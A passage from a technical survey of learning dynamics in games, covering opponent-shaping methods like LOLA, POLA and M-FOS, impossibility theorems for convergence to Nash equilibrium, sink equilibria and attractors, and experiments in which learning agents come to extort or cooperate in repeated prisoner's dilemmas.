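LOLA's rest points also depend on how the players' parameters represent their actions. In the tandem game, suppose each player controls a parameter equal to twice its force. The forces and losses are unchanged, but a given step in the parameter changes the force by half as much, and the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter is also halved. Together these changes are equivalent to dividing α by 4. At α = 0.1, first-order LOLA learners then rest at s = 1.056 instead of 1.333. If the parameter is half the force, α is in effect 0.4, and they diverge. The ordinary critical points stay on s = 1 in both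 cases. The critical points can therefore be found from the game alone, but predicting where LOLA learners will rest also requires knowing their lookahead rate and their parameters.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found the same problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA normally learns tit-for-tat when each policy is a list of five probabilities, but it failed to do so after they re-expressed the parameters in a way that left the same policies available. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection, and two networks that behaved identically could behave very differently after a single LOLA update. This is especially awkward when a learner has to infer its opponent's policy from the opponent's actions, because it cannot tell which parameters produced them.

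Zhao and colleagues' alternative, POLA, chooses each player's new policy by minimising the player's loss plus a penalty for changing its behaviour, and assumes that the opponent does the same. They proved that the result does not depend on how the policies are parameterised, provided each of these minimisation problems has a unique solution. Solving the problems exactly is usually impractical, so they used approximations, which learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA.

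POLA still needs a measure of how much behaviour has changed and a weight for the penalty. In the tandem game, suppose the penalty is the squared change in a player's force divided by 2α. The players then rest at s = 1 + 2α + 4α², or 1.24 at α = 0.1. This point no longer depends on how the players' forces are parameterized, but it does depend on the weight of the penalty.

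## Impossibility results for global convergence

LookAhead, SOS, COLA and POLA each repair a particular fault in an earlier learning rule. A more ambitious aim is a rule that converges to an equilibrium in every game, from every starting point. Three theorems show that large classes of rules cannot do this. The theorems make different assumptions about the rules, so one theorem may apply to a rule that another does not cover.

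### Uncoupled learners and Jordan's game

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) is about players who adjust their strategies continuously over time. Such dynamics are uncoupled if no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions. This class is much wider than naive learning, because a player may respond to everyone's current strategies and to its own payoffs, and need not be trying to earn more. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth uncoupled dynamics converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium. Convergence here means that play approaches the equilibrium from every starting point, and exponentially fast once it is close.

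A game that James Jordan introduced in 1993 gives a short proof. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player gets 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone plays heads with probability 1/2.

Now suppose that player i gets aᵢ instead of 1 for playing heads when the next player plays tails, where aᵢ is close to 1. Player i is indifferent between heads and tails when the next player plays heads with probability aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ). In equilibrium, each player's probability therefore depends on someone else's payoffs. The proof uses this as follows:

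1. Raise a₃ from 1 to about 1.083 and leave the other payoffs alone. Player 1's equilibrium probability of heads rises to 0.52, and the others' stay at 1/2.
2. Convergent dynamics must be at rest at the equilibrium, so player 1 does not move at (0.52, 1/2, 1/2).
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same as in Jordan's game. If player 1 is uncoupled, it does not move at (0.52, 1/2, 1/2) in Jordan's game either.
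4. The same argument works for any probability near 1/2. While the other two play 1/2, player 1's rate of change stays at zero as its own probability varies. The corresponding statement holds for players 2 and 3.

By step 4, the matrix of derivatives of the three rates of change with respect to the three probabilities has only zeros on its diagonal at the equilibrium of Jordan's game. The sum of its eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries (the trace), so it is also zero. But convergence requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which would make the sum negative. Therefore no uncoupled dynamics can converge both in Jordan's game and in all the games close to it.

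For naive learners, the eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i, so the learners spiral away from the equilibrium unless all three start with the same probability of heads.

Hart and Mas-Colell stress that the obstacle is a lack of information, not a lack of rationality. If the players could use each other's payoffs, they could work out the equilibrium and move towards it. In special classes of games, a player's own payoffs reveal enough about the others'. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, one player's payoffs determine the other's, and some uncoupled dynamics converge. Uncoupled learners can also reach correlated equilibria in every game, as no-swap-regret learners do. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a law of conservation of coordination, under which some coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the dynamics.

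### Random search with a short memory

The 2003 theorem covers deterministic rules that respond only to the current state. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) lets players randomise and remember past rounds. They see everyone's actions but know only their own payoffs.

If they remember only the last round, the impossibility returns. A player who has just given a best reply must repeat it, because the current outcome could be the only equilibrium of another game in which that player has the same payoffs. In some games, the players cannot reach the equilibrium unless someone breaks this rule. (Two-player games in which every best reply is unique are an exception.)

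A memory of two rounds is enough to reach a pure Nash equilibrium whenever the game has one. A player repeats its last action if no player changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Once the players have repeated a pure equilibrium, they stay there forever, and from any other state they have some chance of playing one twice in a row. In the shared dilemma, two players who start from repeated mutual cooperation settle at mutual defection (DD) after about 17 rounds on average.

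This kind of search gets much slower as games grow. If 20 players each choose between two actions at random, they play a particular combination about once in a million rounds.

When the only equilibria are mixed, a longer memory can bring the players' long-run frequencies close to an equilibrium, but this does not guarantee sensible play. In the simplest version of the rule, players settle into a repeating sequence once each one's frequencies are nearly a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies, they could alternate forever between both showing heads and both showing tails. Each player would show heads half the time, as in equilibrium, yet Row would win every round. A learning-aware Column would notice the pattern and switch.

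### A market with nowhere to settle

Gradient descent on a single loss does have a global guarantee. If the loss tends to infinity in every direction and meets mild smoothness conditions, small enough steps always lead to a critical point. Letcher proves that two players have no comparable guarantee, even in what he calls a market, where their interaction is zero-sum but each may also have a private term in its loss. The losses in his example are

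L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g

L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g

where g = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)].

Both losses tend to infinity in every direction. The only critical point is the origin, where the game Jacobian has rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its symmetric part is negative definite, so the origin is a strict maximum, meaning either player could lower its loss by moving slightly in either direction while the other stayed put. The terms xy and −xy prevent the players from settling elsewhere. Player 1 wants x to have the opposite sign to y, while player 2 wants y to have the same sign as x, so they keep circling the origin.

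An algorithm's parameters can then meet one of four fates:

1. They grow without limit, and both losses become infinite.
2. They converge to the strict maximum.
3. They converge to a point that is not critical, where some player could still lower its loss by following its gradient.
4. They stay bounded but never converge.

Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it rests only at critical points and, with suitable settings, almost never converges to a strict maximum. In this market, a reasonable algorithm must either diverge or keep moving forever. The result covers any rule that computes new parameters from earlier ones, with or without memory or randomness, because the difficulty lies in the game itself. Letcher ran several existing methods 1,000 times with a learning rate of 0.01, and every run ended in a cycle.

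Letcher also uses this market to construct a strict minimum that learners almost always miss. He changes the losses inside a small circle around the origin, which makes the origin a strict minimum and creates no other critical points. The gradients outside the circle are unchanged, so learners who never enter it behave as they did in the original market. If learners start at a random point in a disc of radius 1 and the circle has radius 0.01, only one start in 10,000 is inside the circle. For any reasonable algorithm and any bounded, continuous distribution of starting points, shrinking the circle can make the probability of convergence as low as one likes.

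The original market also rules out any general measure of progress. In ordinary training, the loss falls until the algorithm comes to rest. In this market, if a reasonable algorithm's parameters stay bounded, no continuous quantity with a lower bound can fall in this way.

One might still hope for convergence in games that are entirely zero-sum. Letcher's second example has losses

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 = −L₂

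and again its only critical point is a strict maximum at the origin. He proves that naive learning, LookAhead, LOLA, SOS and several other methods almost never converge in this game if their step sizes are small enough. Their steps lead inwards when the players are far from the origin and outwards when they are close to it. Naive learners who take very small steps end up circling at a distance of between 1 and about 1.41. Every quarter turn swaps the two players' losses, so each player averages zero over a full circuit, which is also its loss at the origin. On average, then, the failure to converge costs neither player anything here.

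Letcher built these games for the purpose and leaves open whether such cycles arise in large practical systems. He also suggests researchers may have to accept cycles as solutions, though oscillating behaviour would be dangerous in applications such as self-driving cars.

### A ring of equilibria

In an ordinary game with finitely many actions, mixed strategies stay bounded and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that convergence can still fail, developing a result from their earlier paper *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. They consider any continuous rule that determines the players' later mixed strategies from their current ones without memory or randomness, including rules that use everyone's payoffs.

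The result depends on a precise definition of where dynamics end up. A point is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0 and T > 0, one can start there and return by following the dynamics for finitely many stretches, each lasting at least T, with a jump smaller than ε after each stretch. Rest points and points on cycles are chain recurrent, but other points can be too. Suppose every point on a circle moves clockwise except a rest point at the top. Every point ends up at the top, but a tiny jump past it starts another lap, so the whole circle is chain recurrent.

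Charles Conley proved in 1978 that all dynamics of this kind have a Lyapunov function, a continuous quantity that falls steadily everywhere outside the chain recurrent set. Play therefore always approaches that set. (*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, by Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), proposes these sets as predictions in place of Nash equilibria.)

The counterexample is a game from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Its pure Nash equilibria are in bold.

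| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| Middle | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| Bottom | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

If Row plays Top, Column gets 1 from either Left or Right, and Top is a best reply to any mixture of the two. Top paired with any such mixture is therefore an equilibrium, and these equilibria form a line between two of the bold cells. Five similar lines join the rest, so the equilibria form a six-sided ring.

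This ring cannot be the entire chain recurrent set. If it were, the dynamics would eventually carry every starting point into a thin tube around the ring. The space of all mixed strategies has no holes, so a loop that runs once around the ring can shrink to a point there. Applying the dynamics to each stage of the shrinking would give a loop that shrinks to a point while staying inside the tube. But a loop that runs around the tube cannot shrink to a point without leaving it. Under any dynamics, some players must therefore cycle, converge to something other than a Nash equilibrium, or abandon an equilibrium.

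The theorem excludes only convergence that withstands arbitrarily small disturbances. Biggar and colleagues note that even in this game, simple dynamics can take players to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. For example, the players could head straight for Top and Left, stopping if they meet another equilibrium on the way. But a series of tiny jumps could then take them along the ring, off it somewhere else, and back towards Top and Left. The points on that route are chain recurrent although they are not equilibria.

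The obstacle remains for approximate equilibria. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. According to computations in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the set of ε-equilibria still has a hole when ε is 0.09 (0.27 in the units of the table). As ε increases, the hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12.

As long as the hole remains, the ε-equilibria cannot be the exact chain recurrent set of any dynamics. For small enough ε, this also holds for every game with slightly different payoffs, so this version of the result does not depend on exact ties. However, it requires the long-run set to include every approximate equilibrium, so it does not rule out dynamics that pass through many approximate equilibria and settle at just one.

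### Can players compute the next step?

Ties between best replies matter for exact equilibria. A two-player game is nondegenerate if a mixed strategy that uses k actions never has more than k pure best replies. Such a game has an odd number of equilibria, all isolated. Milionis and colleagues construct convergent dynamics for any such game. They pick one equilibrium and move the players straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the players' total gain from switching to best replies, which is zero only at an equilibrium.

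The construction requires someone to find an equilibrium in advance, and if there are several, the players must agree on one. Finding an equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Computer scientists doubt that P = PPAD, which would mean that every problem in this class has a polynomial-time algorithm.

The conjecture by Biggar and colleagues that the real obstacle is computing each step has a precise form: if every game had convergent dynamics whose individual steps players could compute in polynomial time, then P would equal PPAD. This does not follow directly from the difficulty of finding an equilibrium, because the dynamics could take exponentially many easy steps to get there. Their 2026 paper proves three partial results:

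- If the players head straight for one equilibrium, a single step reveals a line that contains it. An algorithm can find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time, so easy steps would imply P = PPAD.
- Another construction cuts the strategy space into regions that each have their own equilibrium, and blends the directions of motion near the boundaries. A step from a random point aims exactly at an equilibrium if the game has only one, and almost never does if it has several. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so easy steps would let randomised algorithms solve every problem in NP efficiently.
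- If the players could also easily compute a Lyapunov function, they could find equilibria by local search, improving one quantity at each step. PPAD would then equal a smaller class called CLS, which researchers also consider unlikely.

Biggar and colleagues leave the general conjecture open but explain why a standard proof would probably fail. Such a proof would use an algorithm that queries the dynamics' next step at a limited number of points and computes an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary could answer every query with a tiny step of a well-known rule that anyone can compute. Assuming P and PPAD differ, in some games the adversary could afterwards describe convergent dynamics that match all its answers, even though those answers had not helped the algorithm compute an equilibrium.

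Randomness can get around this impossibility too. Milionis and colleagues point out that players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long. They also say that their theorem can extend to players with memory under further assumptions, if the memory counts as part of the state.

### What learning awareness changes

The table shows which kinds of learner each theorem covers.

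| Theorem | Learners who use others' payoffs | Learners with memory | Randomised learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) | No | No | No |
| Letcher, for reasonable algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Milionis and colleagues | Yes | Under further assumptions | No |

A LOLA learner uses its opponents' payoffs, so it is not uncoupled. In Jordan's game, a change in player 3's payoffs could affect how a learning-aware player 1 moves, so step 3 of the proof fails. Such learners may still fail to converge. The original LOLA rule behaves exactly like naive learning in this game because its shaping term is always zero. Player 1 can influence player 2 only through player 3, which takes two steps, and LOLA looks only one step ahead. LookAhead also looks one step ahead, and it fails to converge at every lookahead rate.

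A version of LookAhead that predicts two naive steps by the other players does converge. If player 1 leans towards heads, player 3 leans towards tails, and player 2 then leans towards heads, which hurts player 1. Player 1 anticipates this and moves back towards 1/2, so the diagonal entries of the matrix are now negative. With a lookahead rate between about 0.18 and 0.5, players who start close to the equilibrium and take small steps converge to it, in Jordan's game and in sufficiently close games. Adding the shaping term lets them converge at rates down to about 0.15, but it moves their rest point away from the Nash equilibrium in nearby games where the aᵢ differ.

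Letcher's general theorem does not cover LOLA, which is not a reasonable algorithm in his sense because it can have fixed points that are not critical points, as it does in the tandem game. His direct proof for the zero-sum game fills part of this gap. In that game, LOLA's shaping term equals its anticipation term, so LOLA acts like LookAhead with twice the lookahead rate. The origin still repels LOLA learners at lookahead rates below 1/2. Above 1/2, they can converge to it if their learning rate is set separately and is small enough. But the origin is a strict maximum, so stronger shaping would only replace one kind of failure with another.

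The theorem of Milionis and colleagues applies to LOLA learners who choose mixed strategies in a finite game, if their updates are continuous and depend only on their current strategies. Knowing each other's payoffs doesn't remove the obstacle, which is the shape of the set of equilibria. An agent that models its opponent from past play has memory, so the theorem covers it only under the further assumptions.

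## Cycles, attractors and sink equilibria as predictions

If learning cannot always end at a Nash equilibrium, a prediction may have to be a set of states instead of a single point. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose that the outcome of a game is wherever its players' learning ends up, even if that is a cycle or something larger. They work mainly with the replicator dynamic, in which the proportional growth rate of an action's probability equals the action's expected payoff minus the player's average payoff. This dynamic is the continuous-time limit of exponential weights.

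In matching pennies, replicator players circle the mixed equilibrium forever unless they start there. In a simple coordination game, they almost always end at one of the two pure equilibria rather than the mixed one. Papadimitriou and Piliouras count a state as an outcome if play keeps returning to it even after small disturbances. That makes every state of matching pennies an outcome but excludes the coordination game's mixed equilibrium.

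### Preference graphs and their sinks

In larger games the paths of play can be chaotic, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras approximate them with a graph, now usually called the preference graph. Its nodes are the pure profiles, which specify one action for each player. An arrow leads from one profile to another if they differ only in one player's action and that player gains by the change. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows. In a finite game, a random walk along the arrows eventually enters such a set and stays there, so every finite game has at least one.

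In the shared dilemma, arrows lead from mutual cooperation to the two outcomes with one defector, and from those to mutual defection (DD), which is the only sink equilibrium. In matching pennies, Column wants to switch when the coins match and Row wants to switch when they differ, so the four profiles form a cycle with no exit. In Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, where both players lose 6 when they tie, the sink is a cycle of the six profiles that aren't ties, and the three ties lead into it.

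The content of a sink equilibrium is the set of mixed profiles that can produce only pure profiles in the sink. It is a single point in the dilemma and the whole strategy space in matching pennies. In Hartline's game it consists of six line segments. On each segment, one player mixes two actions while the other's action stays fixed.

### A cycle that pays more than the equilibrium

Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, studied a variant of Jordan's game with unequal payoffs. Player 1 wants to differ from player 3, player 2 from player 1, and player 3 from player 2. A player who succeeds gets 1 for playing heads and M for playing tails, and a player who fails gets 0. The table traces the arrows for M = 9.

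| Profile (players 1, 2, 3) | Payoffs | Next to switch |
|---|---|---|
| H T T | 1, 9, 0 | Player 3 |
| H T H | 0, 9, 1 | Player 1 |
| T T H | 9, 0, 1 | Player 2 |
| T H H | 9, 1, 0 | Player 3 |
| T H T | 0, 1, 9 | Player 1 |
| H H T | 1, 0, 9 | Player 2, back to H T T |

The two missing profiles, HHH and TTT, give everyone 0 and lead into the cycle. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player plays heads with probability 0.1 and has an expected payoff of 0.9, for a total of 2.7. The total on the cycle is always 10, or M + 1 in general, which is the highest the game allows. The Nash total stays below 3 however large M is. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, for M of at least 7, replicator players approach the cycle from every fully mixed starting point except those where all three have the same probability of heads.

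Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an earlier result, however, that the worst sink equilibrium can be far worse than any Nash equilibrium, even in games where every Nash equilibrium gives the best possible total. Low regret alone does not guarantee a high total either. Ligett and Piliouras note in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* that no-regret rules in the worst case cannot beat even the worst Nash equilibrium.

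### Where the arrows mislead

An attractor is a set that draws in all nearby trajectories and keeps those already inside. Researchers in this field reserve the word for sets that contain no smaller set of this kind. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) showed that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game has only finitely many attractors. Biggar and Shames conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that every sink equilibrium lies in an attractor.

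Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. Their three-player counterexample depends on a small piece of a larger game. In that piece, each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and nothing otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any one player can gain by switching, but after that no player gains by switching again, so no series of arrows leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

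Replicator players can get there because they all adjust at once. If all three start with the same small probability w of choosing 1, they stay equal, and w changes at the rate

w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)²

This is positive everywhere except at 0, 1/2 and 1. The players climb towards 1/2, and a tiny nudge past it sends them on to (1, 1, 1). In the full game, extra actions put (0, 0, 0) in one sink equilibrium and (1, 1, 1) in another. An attractor must withstand tiny nudges, so any attractor that contains the first sink equilibrium must also contain the second. Biggar and Papadimitriou call a profile like (0, 0, 0) a local source, because every player in that part of the game prefers to deviate from it. They also built a two-player counterexample with a longer chain of such escapes.

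For two-player games, they also found a condition under which the content of a sink is an attractor. It applies to every two-by-two block of the payoff table with exactly three of its four cells in the sink. At the cell diagonally opposite the one outside the sink, Row's gain from switching within the block plus Column's gain from doing so must be at most zero. In Hartline's game, one player would gain 2 and the other would lose 2 at each such cell, so the sum is zero and the six-cycle meets the condition. All sinks of two-player zero-sum games also meet it.

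The condition uses the sizes of the payoffs, which the arrows leave out. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) shows that these sizes matter for the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family. If a set is stable, no arrows lead out of the group of pure profiles it contains. When that group consists of every combination of some subset of each player's actions, having no exits is also enough for stability. Otherwise it may not be enough, and in one of the paper's three-player games, learners who start arbitrarily close to a set with no exits drift away from it.

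### Which cycles are stable?

Cycles are easier to analyse. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) begins with players who always choose the action that would have earned most so far, a continuous form of fictitious play. Between switches, each action's total grows at a constant rate, so a lap of the cycle multiplies the list of totals by a fixed matrix. The cycle is stable if the matrix has a real eigenvalue greater than 1 that exceeds all the others in absolute value, and if players who start along its eigenvector visit the profiles in the cycle's order and spend some time at each. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable for these players exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic.

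In the three-player game with M = 9, suppose play has just reached HTT. Player 2 has just switched, so it starts out indifferent. Player 1's total for heads is p above its total for tails, and player 3's total for heads is n below its total for tails.

1. At HTT, player 3's deficit shrinks by 1 per unit of time, so this profile lasts for a time n. Player 1's lead grows to p + n.
2. At HTH, player 1's lead shrinks by 9 per unit of time, so this profile lasts for (p + n)/9.
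3. Play reaches TTH, where the situation is the same with the roles rotated. The new lead is (p + n)/9 and the new deficit is p + 10n.

The larger eigenvalue of this step is about 10.01, so the cycle is stable. A lap consists of three such steps, so each lap takes about 1,000 times as long as the last. By the time play leaves HTT, the players have spent about 89% of their history there. Each player's running average payoff keeps swinging between its Nash payoff of 0.9 and about 8.2. The cycle therefore predicts the players' combined payoff well, but any one player's average depends heavily on when it is measured.

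In matching pennies the corresponding eigenvalue is 1. Each lap takes as long as the last, and play always depends on where it started, so Biggar and Papadimitriou don't count this cycle as stable. Cycles of four profiles are a special case. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that every cycle that is a sink equilibrium is a replicator attractor, whatever the sizes of the gains along it. Some cycles with arrows leading out of them are also stable, provided the players start with fully mixed strategies. The eigenvalue test is fast for a given cycle, but how hard it is to find a stable cycle is still an open question.

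### How much do sinks rule out?

If a game has several sinks, a prediction requires a further rule to choose between them. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) treat a game as a map from a distribution of starting points to a distribution over sinks. At a pure profile, each arrow's probability is proportional to the gain of the player who switches.

Suppose a coordination game pays each player 10 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. From a mismatch, one player can gain 10 by switching and the other 3, so play moves to A with probability 10/13. If all four pure profiles are equally likely at the start, play ends at A about 63% of the time. Under the noiseless replicator dynamic, with starting probabilities drawn uniformly, it ends there about 86% of the time. The prediction therefore depends a good deal on assumptions about how play begins,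 which the payoffs do not determine.

A sink can also be too large to be informative. According to *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023), the predicted set for a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium is the entire strategy space. A sink can even include an action that is always worse than another. Suppose Column in matching pennies has a third option that always pays it 1 less than tails but is otherwise identical. When both players show heads, Column does better by switching to the third option, so an arrow leads there. All six profiles then belong to the sink, although replicator players who start with fully mixed strategies eventually abandon the third option. Biggar and Papadimitriou's 2025 paper gives an example of this kind and suggests that weaker notions of convergence might allow sharper predictions.

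When a game is given as a full payoff table, finding the sinks takes less computation than finding a Nash equilibrium. Hakim and colleagues show that it can be done in time nearly proportional to the size of the table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. For games described more compactly, such as by a network of who affects whom, finding the sinks is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general algorithm is very unlikely.

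### Repeated games and learning-aware players

Conditional strategies make the table large even with two players. In the repeated shared dilemma, a deterministic strategy that remembers one round specifies five moves, so there are 32 such strategies and 1,024 profiles. A strategy that remembers two rounds specifies 21 moves, which gives about two million strategies and over four trillion profiles.

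Ties matter even with very few strategies. If the players can choose only between always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, the sinks depend on whether a switch that leaves a player's payoff unchanged counts as an arrow.

| Players care about | Only strict gains count | Ties count too |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run averages | Both always defect; both play tit-for-tat | All nine profiles |
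| Discounted payoffs, γ = 0.9 | Both always defect; both play tit-for-tat | Both always defect |

If players can also make moves that leave their own payoff unchanged, a player facing tit-for-tat can drift to unconditional cooperation, which gives the other player a reason to defect. A defector can later drift back to tit-for-tat if payoffs are long-run averages, but not if they are discounted, because tit-for-tat loses the first round against a defector. Papadimitriou and Piliouras drew arrows only for strict gains. Hakim and colleagues also draw them for ties, because the theorem linking sinks to the replicator dynamic requires it, but they treat moves between ties as extremely slow. In that case, cooperation between tit-for-tat players could last a very long time without being the final outcome.

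Papadimitriou and Piliouras also discuss an objection that applies directly to learning-aware agents. If the others follow a known dynamic, a player can predict them and may gain by doing something else. In the three-player game, suppose player 3 stops learning and plays heads 11% of the time. Player 1 then learns tails, player 2 learns heads, and player 3 earns about 8 in every round. The total is still 10, but play no longer cycles. Papadimitriou and Piliouras answer that such a deviation is a new dynamic, and they hope for convergence theorems that cover it as well. The existing theorems rely on properties of the replicator dynamic and its relatives that LOLA learners need not share, such as never reviving an action whose probability is zero.

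One could instead put the learning rules in the graph. *α-Rank* (2019) ranks game-playing agents in a similar way. In Foerster and colleagues' comparison for the repeated dilemma, LOLA was the better reply both to naive learning and to itself, so the only sink in a graph with just these two rules is a pair of LOLA learners.

A useful version would need much more:

- **A finite list of rules.** The list would have to include their settings, because LOLA's behaviour changes with its lookahead rate and parameters. Ten algorithms with ten lookahead rates each would already require 10,000 pairings.
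- **Payoffs for every pairing.** Researchers would have to average over starting points, decide whether earnings during learning count, and run enough trials to be sure which way each arrow points.
- **A model of how designers switch.** Arrows describe designers who change one rule at a time and take the other's rule as given. If designers anticipate each other's switches, they are learning-aware players in the larger game, and its arrows can mislead in the same way.

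## How the concepts fare against experiments with mutual shaping

A graph of learning rules needs a payoff for every pairing, and Lu and colleagues published a small set in 2022. They paired four rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays each player −1 for mutual cooperation (CC), −2 for mutual defection (DD), 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. The discount factor is 0.96. Each player starts with a random policy that depends only on the previous round, and updates it 100 times. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) trains against its opponent over many such runs to learn which policy to choose at each update. The "learned start" rule also trains beforehand, but it learns only a good starting policy and then updates naively. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and the table shows the average payoff to the rule in each row.

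| | Against naive | Against learned start | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.98 | −1.28 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| Learned start | −1.25 | −1.17 | −1.15 | −1.86 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.04 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.67 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

M-FOS is the best reply to all four rules, so a pair of M-FOS learners is the only equilibrium in this table. A pair of LOLA learners was an equilibrium when designers could choose only between LOLA and naive learning, but it no longer is. The size of M-FOS's advantage depends on how it trains. The table uses the better of two training methods for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated, earning −1.03 and −1.02. Unlike LOLA, M-FOS also had practice against each opponent.

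The naive learner got −2.14 against M-FOS, although it could have secured −2 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then kept switching between partial exploitation and outright defection. The naive learner's policy swung back and forth because one gradient step was too small to reach a best reply.

Two LOLA learners did far worse in Chicken, where both players get 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. The LOLA learners averaged −85.96, so they crashed most of the time. A naive learner averaged −0.97 against LOLA, so either designer could have raised their average payoff by about 85 by switching to naive learning. The LOLA pair is therefore not an equilibrium between learning rules, but a concept that describes where LOLA's updates lead has to include the crash.

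### From extortion to cooperation

M-FOS also learned a form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In the shared dilemma, for example, suppose a player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and never after mutual defection. Whatever its opponent does, the player's long-run average exceeds 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does. An opponent that always cooperates gets about 1.91, while the extorter gets 3.73. An opponent that always defects gets only 1, so a learner that adapts will learn to cooperate despite the unequal payoffs.

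Two players who both use this policy end up at DD, because they cannot both gain three times as much as the other. But either could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.91 by cooperating unconditionally, so if both keep learning, each has a reason to become more cooperative. This explains why mutual extortion is unstable, but not why the players should end up with equal shares.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), by Meulemans and others, uses this idea to explain cooperation. Its agents learn over a horizon long enough to include several of their co-players' updates. According to Weis and colleagues' summary of the argument, playing against naive learners teaches learning-aware agents to extort instead of always defecting. When these agents then play each other, their attempts at extortion make both more cooperative.

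### Cooperation without a built-in model of learning

Weis and colleagues tested whether this could happen without separate naive and learning-aware agents. Each episode is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, and the agents are small neural networks that read the episode's whole history. In each round, both agents get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that remembers one round and has five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces.

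Across ten random seeds, the learning agents came to cooperate both when trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and when trained with the prediction-based method behind predictive equilibrium.

Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead:

- **No fixed strategies.** The agents trained only against another learning agent.
- **Opponents identified in advance.** At the start of each episode, the agent received a fixed opponent's five probabilities, or a signal that its opponent was another learner.

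Removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing the predictive agents' initial training data with random actions, so the comparison changed two things. The A2C agents also defected, even though they had no such initial training, so the change of data cannot fully explain the defection.

Weis and colleagues then studied the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, and it learned to recognise an opponent during an episode and move towards a best reply. Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to cooperate just enough to keep the frozen one cooperating, while taking the larger share. It earned about 0.9 a round with the predictive method, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and about 1.25 with A2C.

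Finally, Weis and colleagues let two extorters train against each other. With the predictive method, each drew the other into cooperating more as an episode went on, and training then reinforced the change. The A2C extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the seed. They attribute this to unstable training.

This chain also explains why identifying opponents undermines cooperation. An agent that must work out who it faces has to adapt within the episode, so other agents can extort it. An agent that can identify another learner from the start can keep a separate policy for learners and defect against them. In J. V. Howard's tournament, by contrast, programs cooperated because they could recognise each other. MIRROR reads its opponent's full text and makes its cooperation depend on that text, while these agents learn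 only that the opponent is a learner.

Ordinary game theory offers another possible explanation. If both players know that a game lasts 100 rounds, reasoning backwards from the last round leads them to defect throughout. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that this argument can fail if a player might be facing someone committed to tit-for-tat. Even a selfish player may then cooperate for most of the game so that its opponent keeps believing it might be playing tit-for-tat. Some random fixed strategies resemble tit-for-tat. Removing them or identifying opponents would remove the uncertainty, and each change did lead to defection. But the extortion seen early in training supports Weis and colleagues' account, and they consider 100 rounds long enough for such small networks to behave as if the game had no end. Deciding between the explanations would require working out the equilibria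 for this mixture of opponents.

### Language models that shape each other's training

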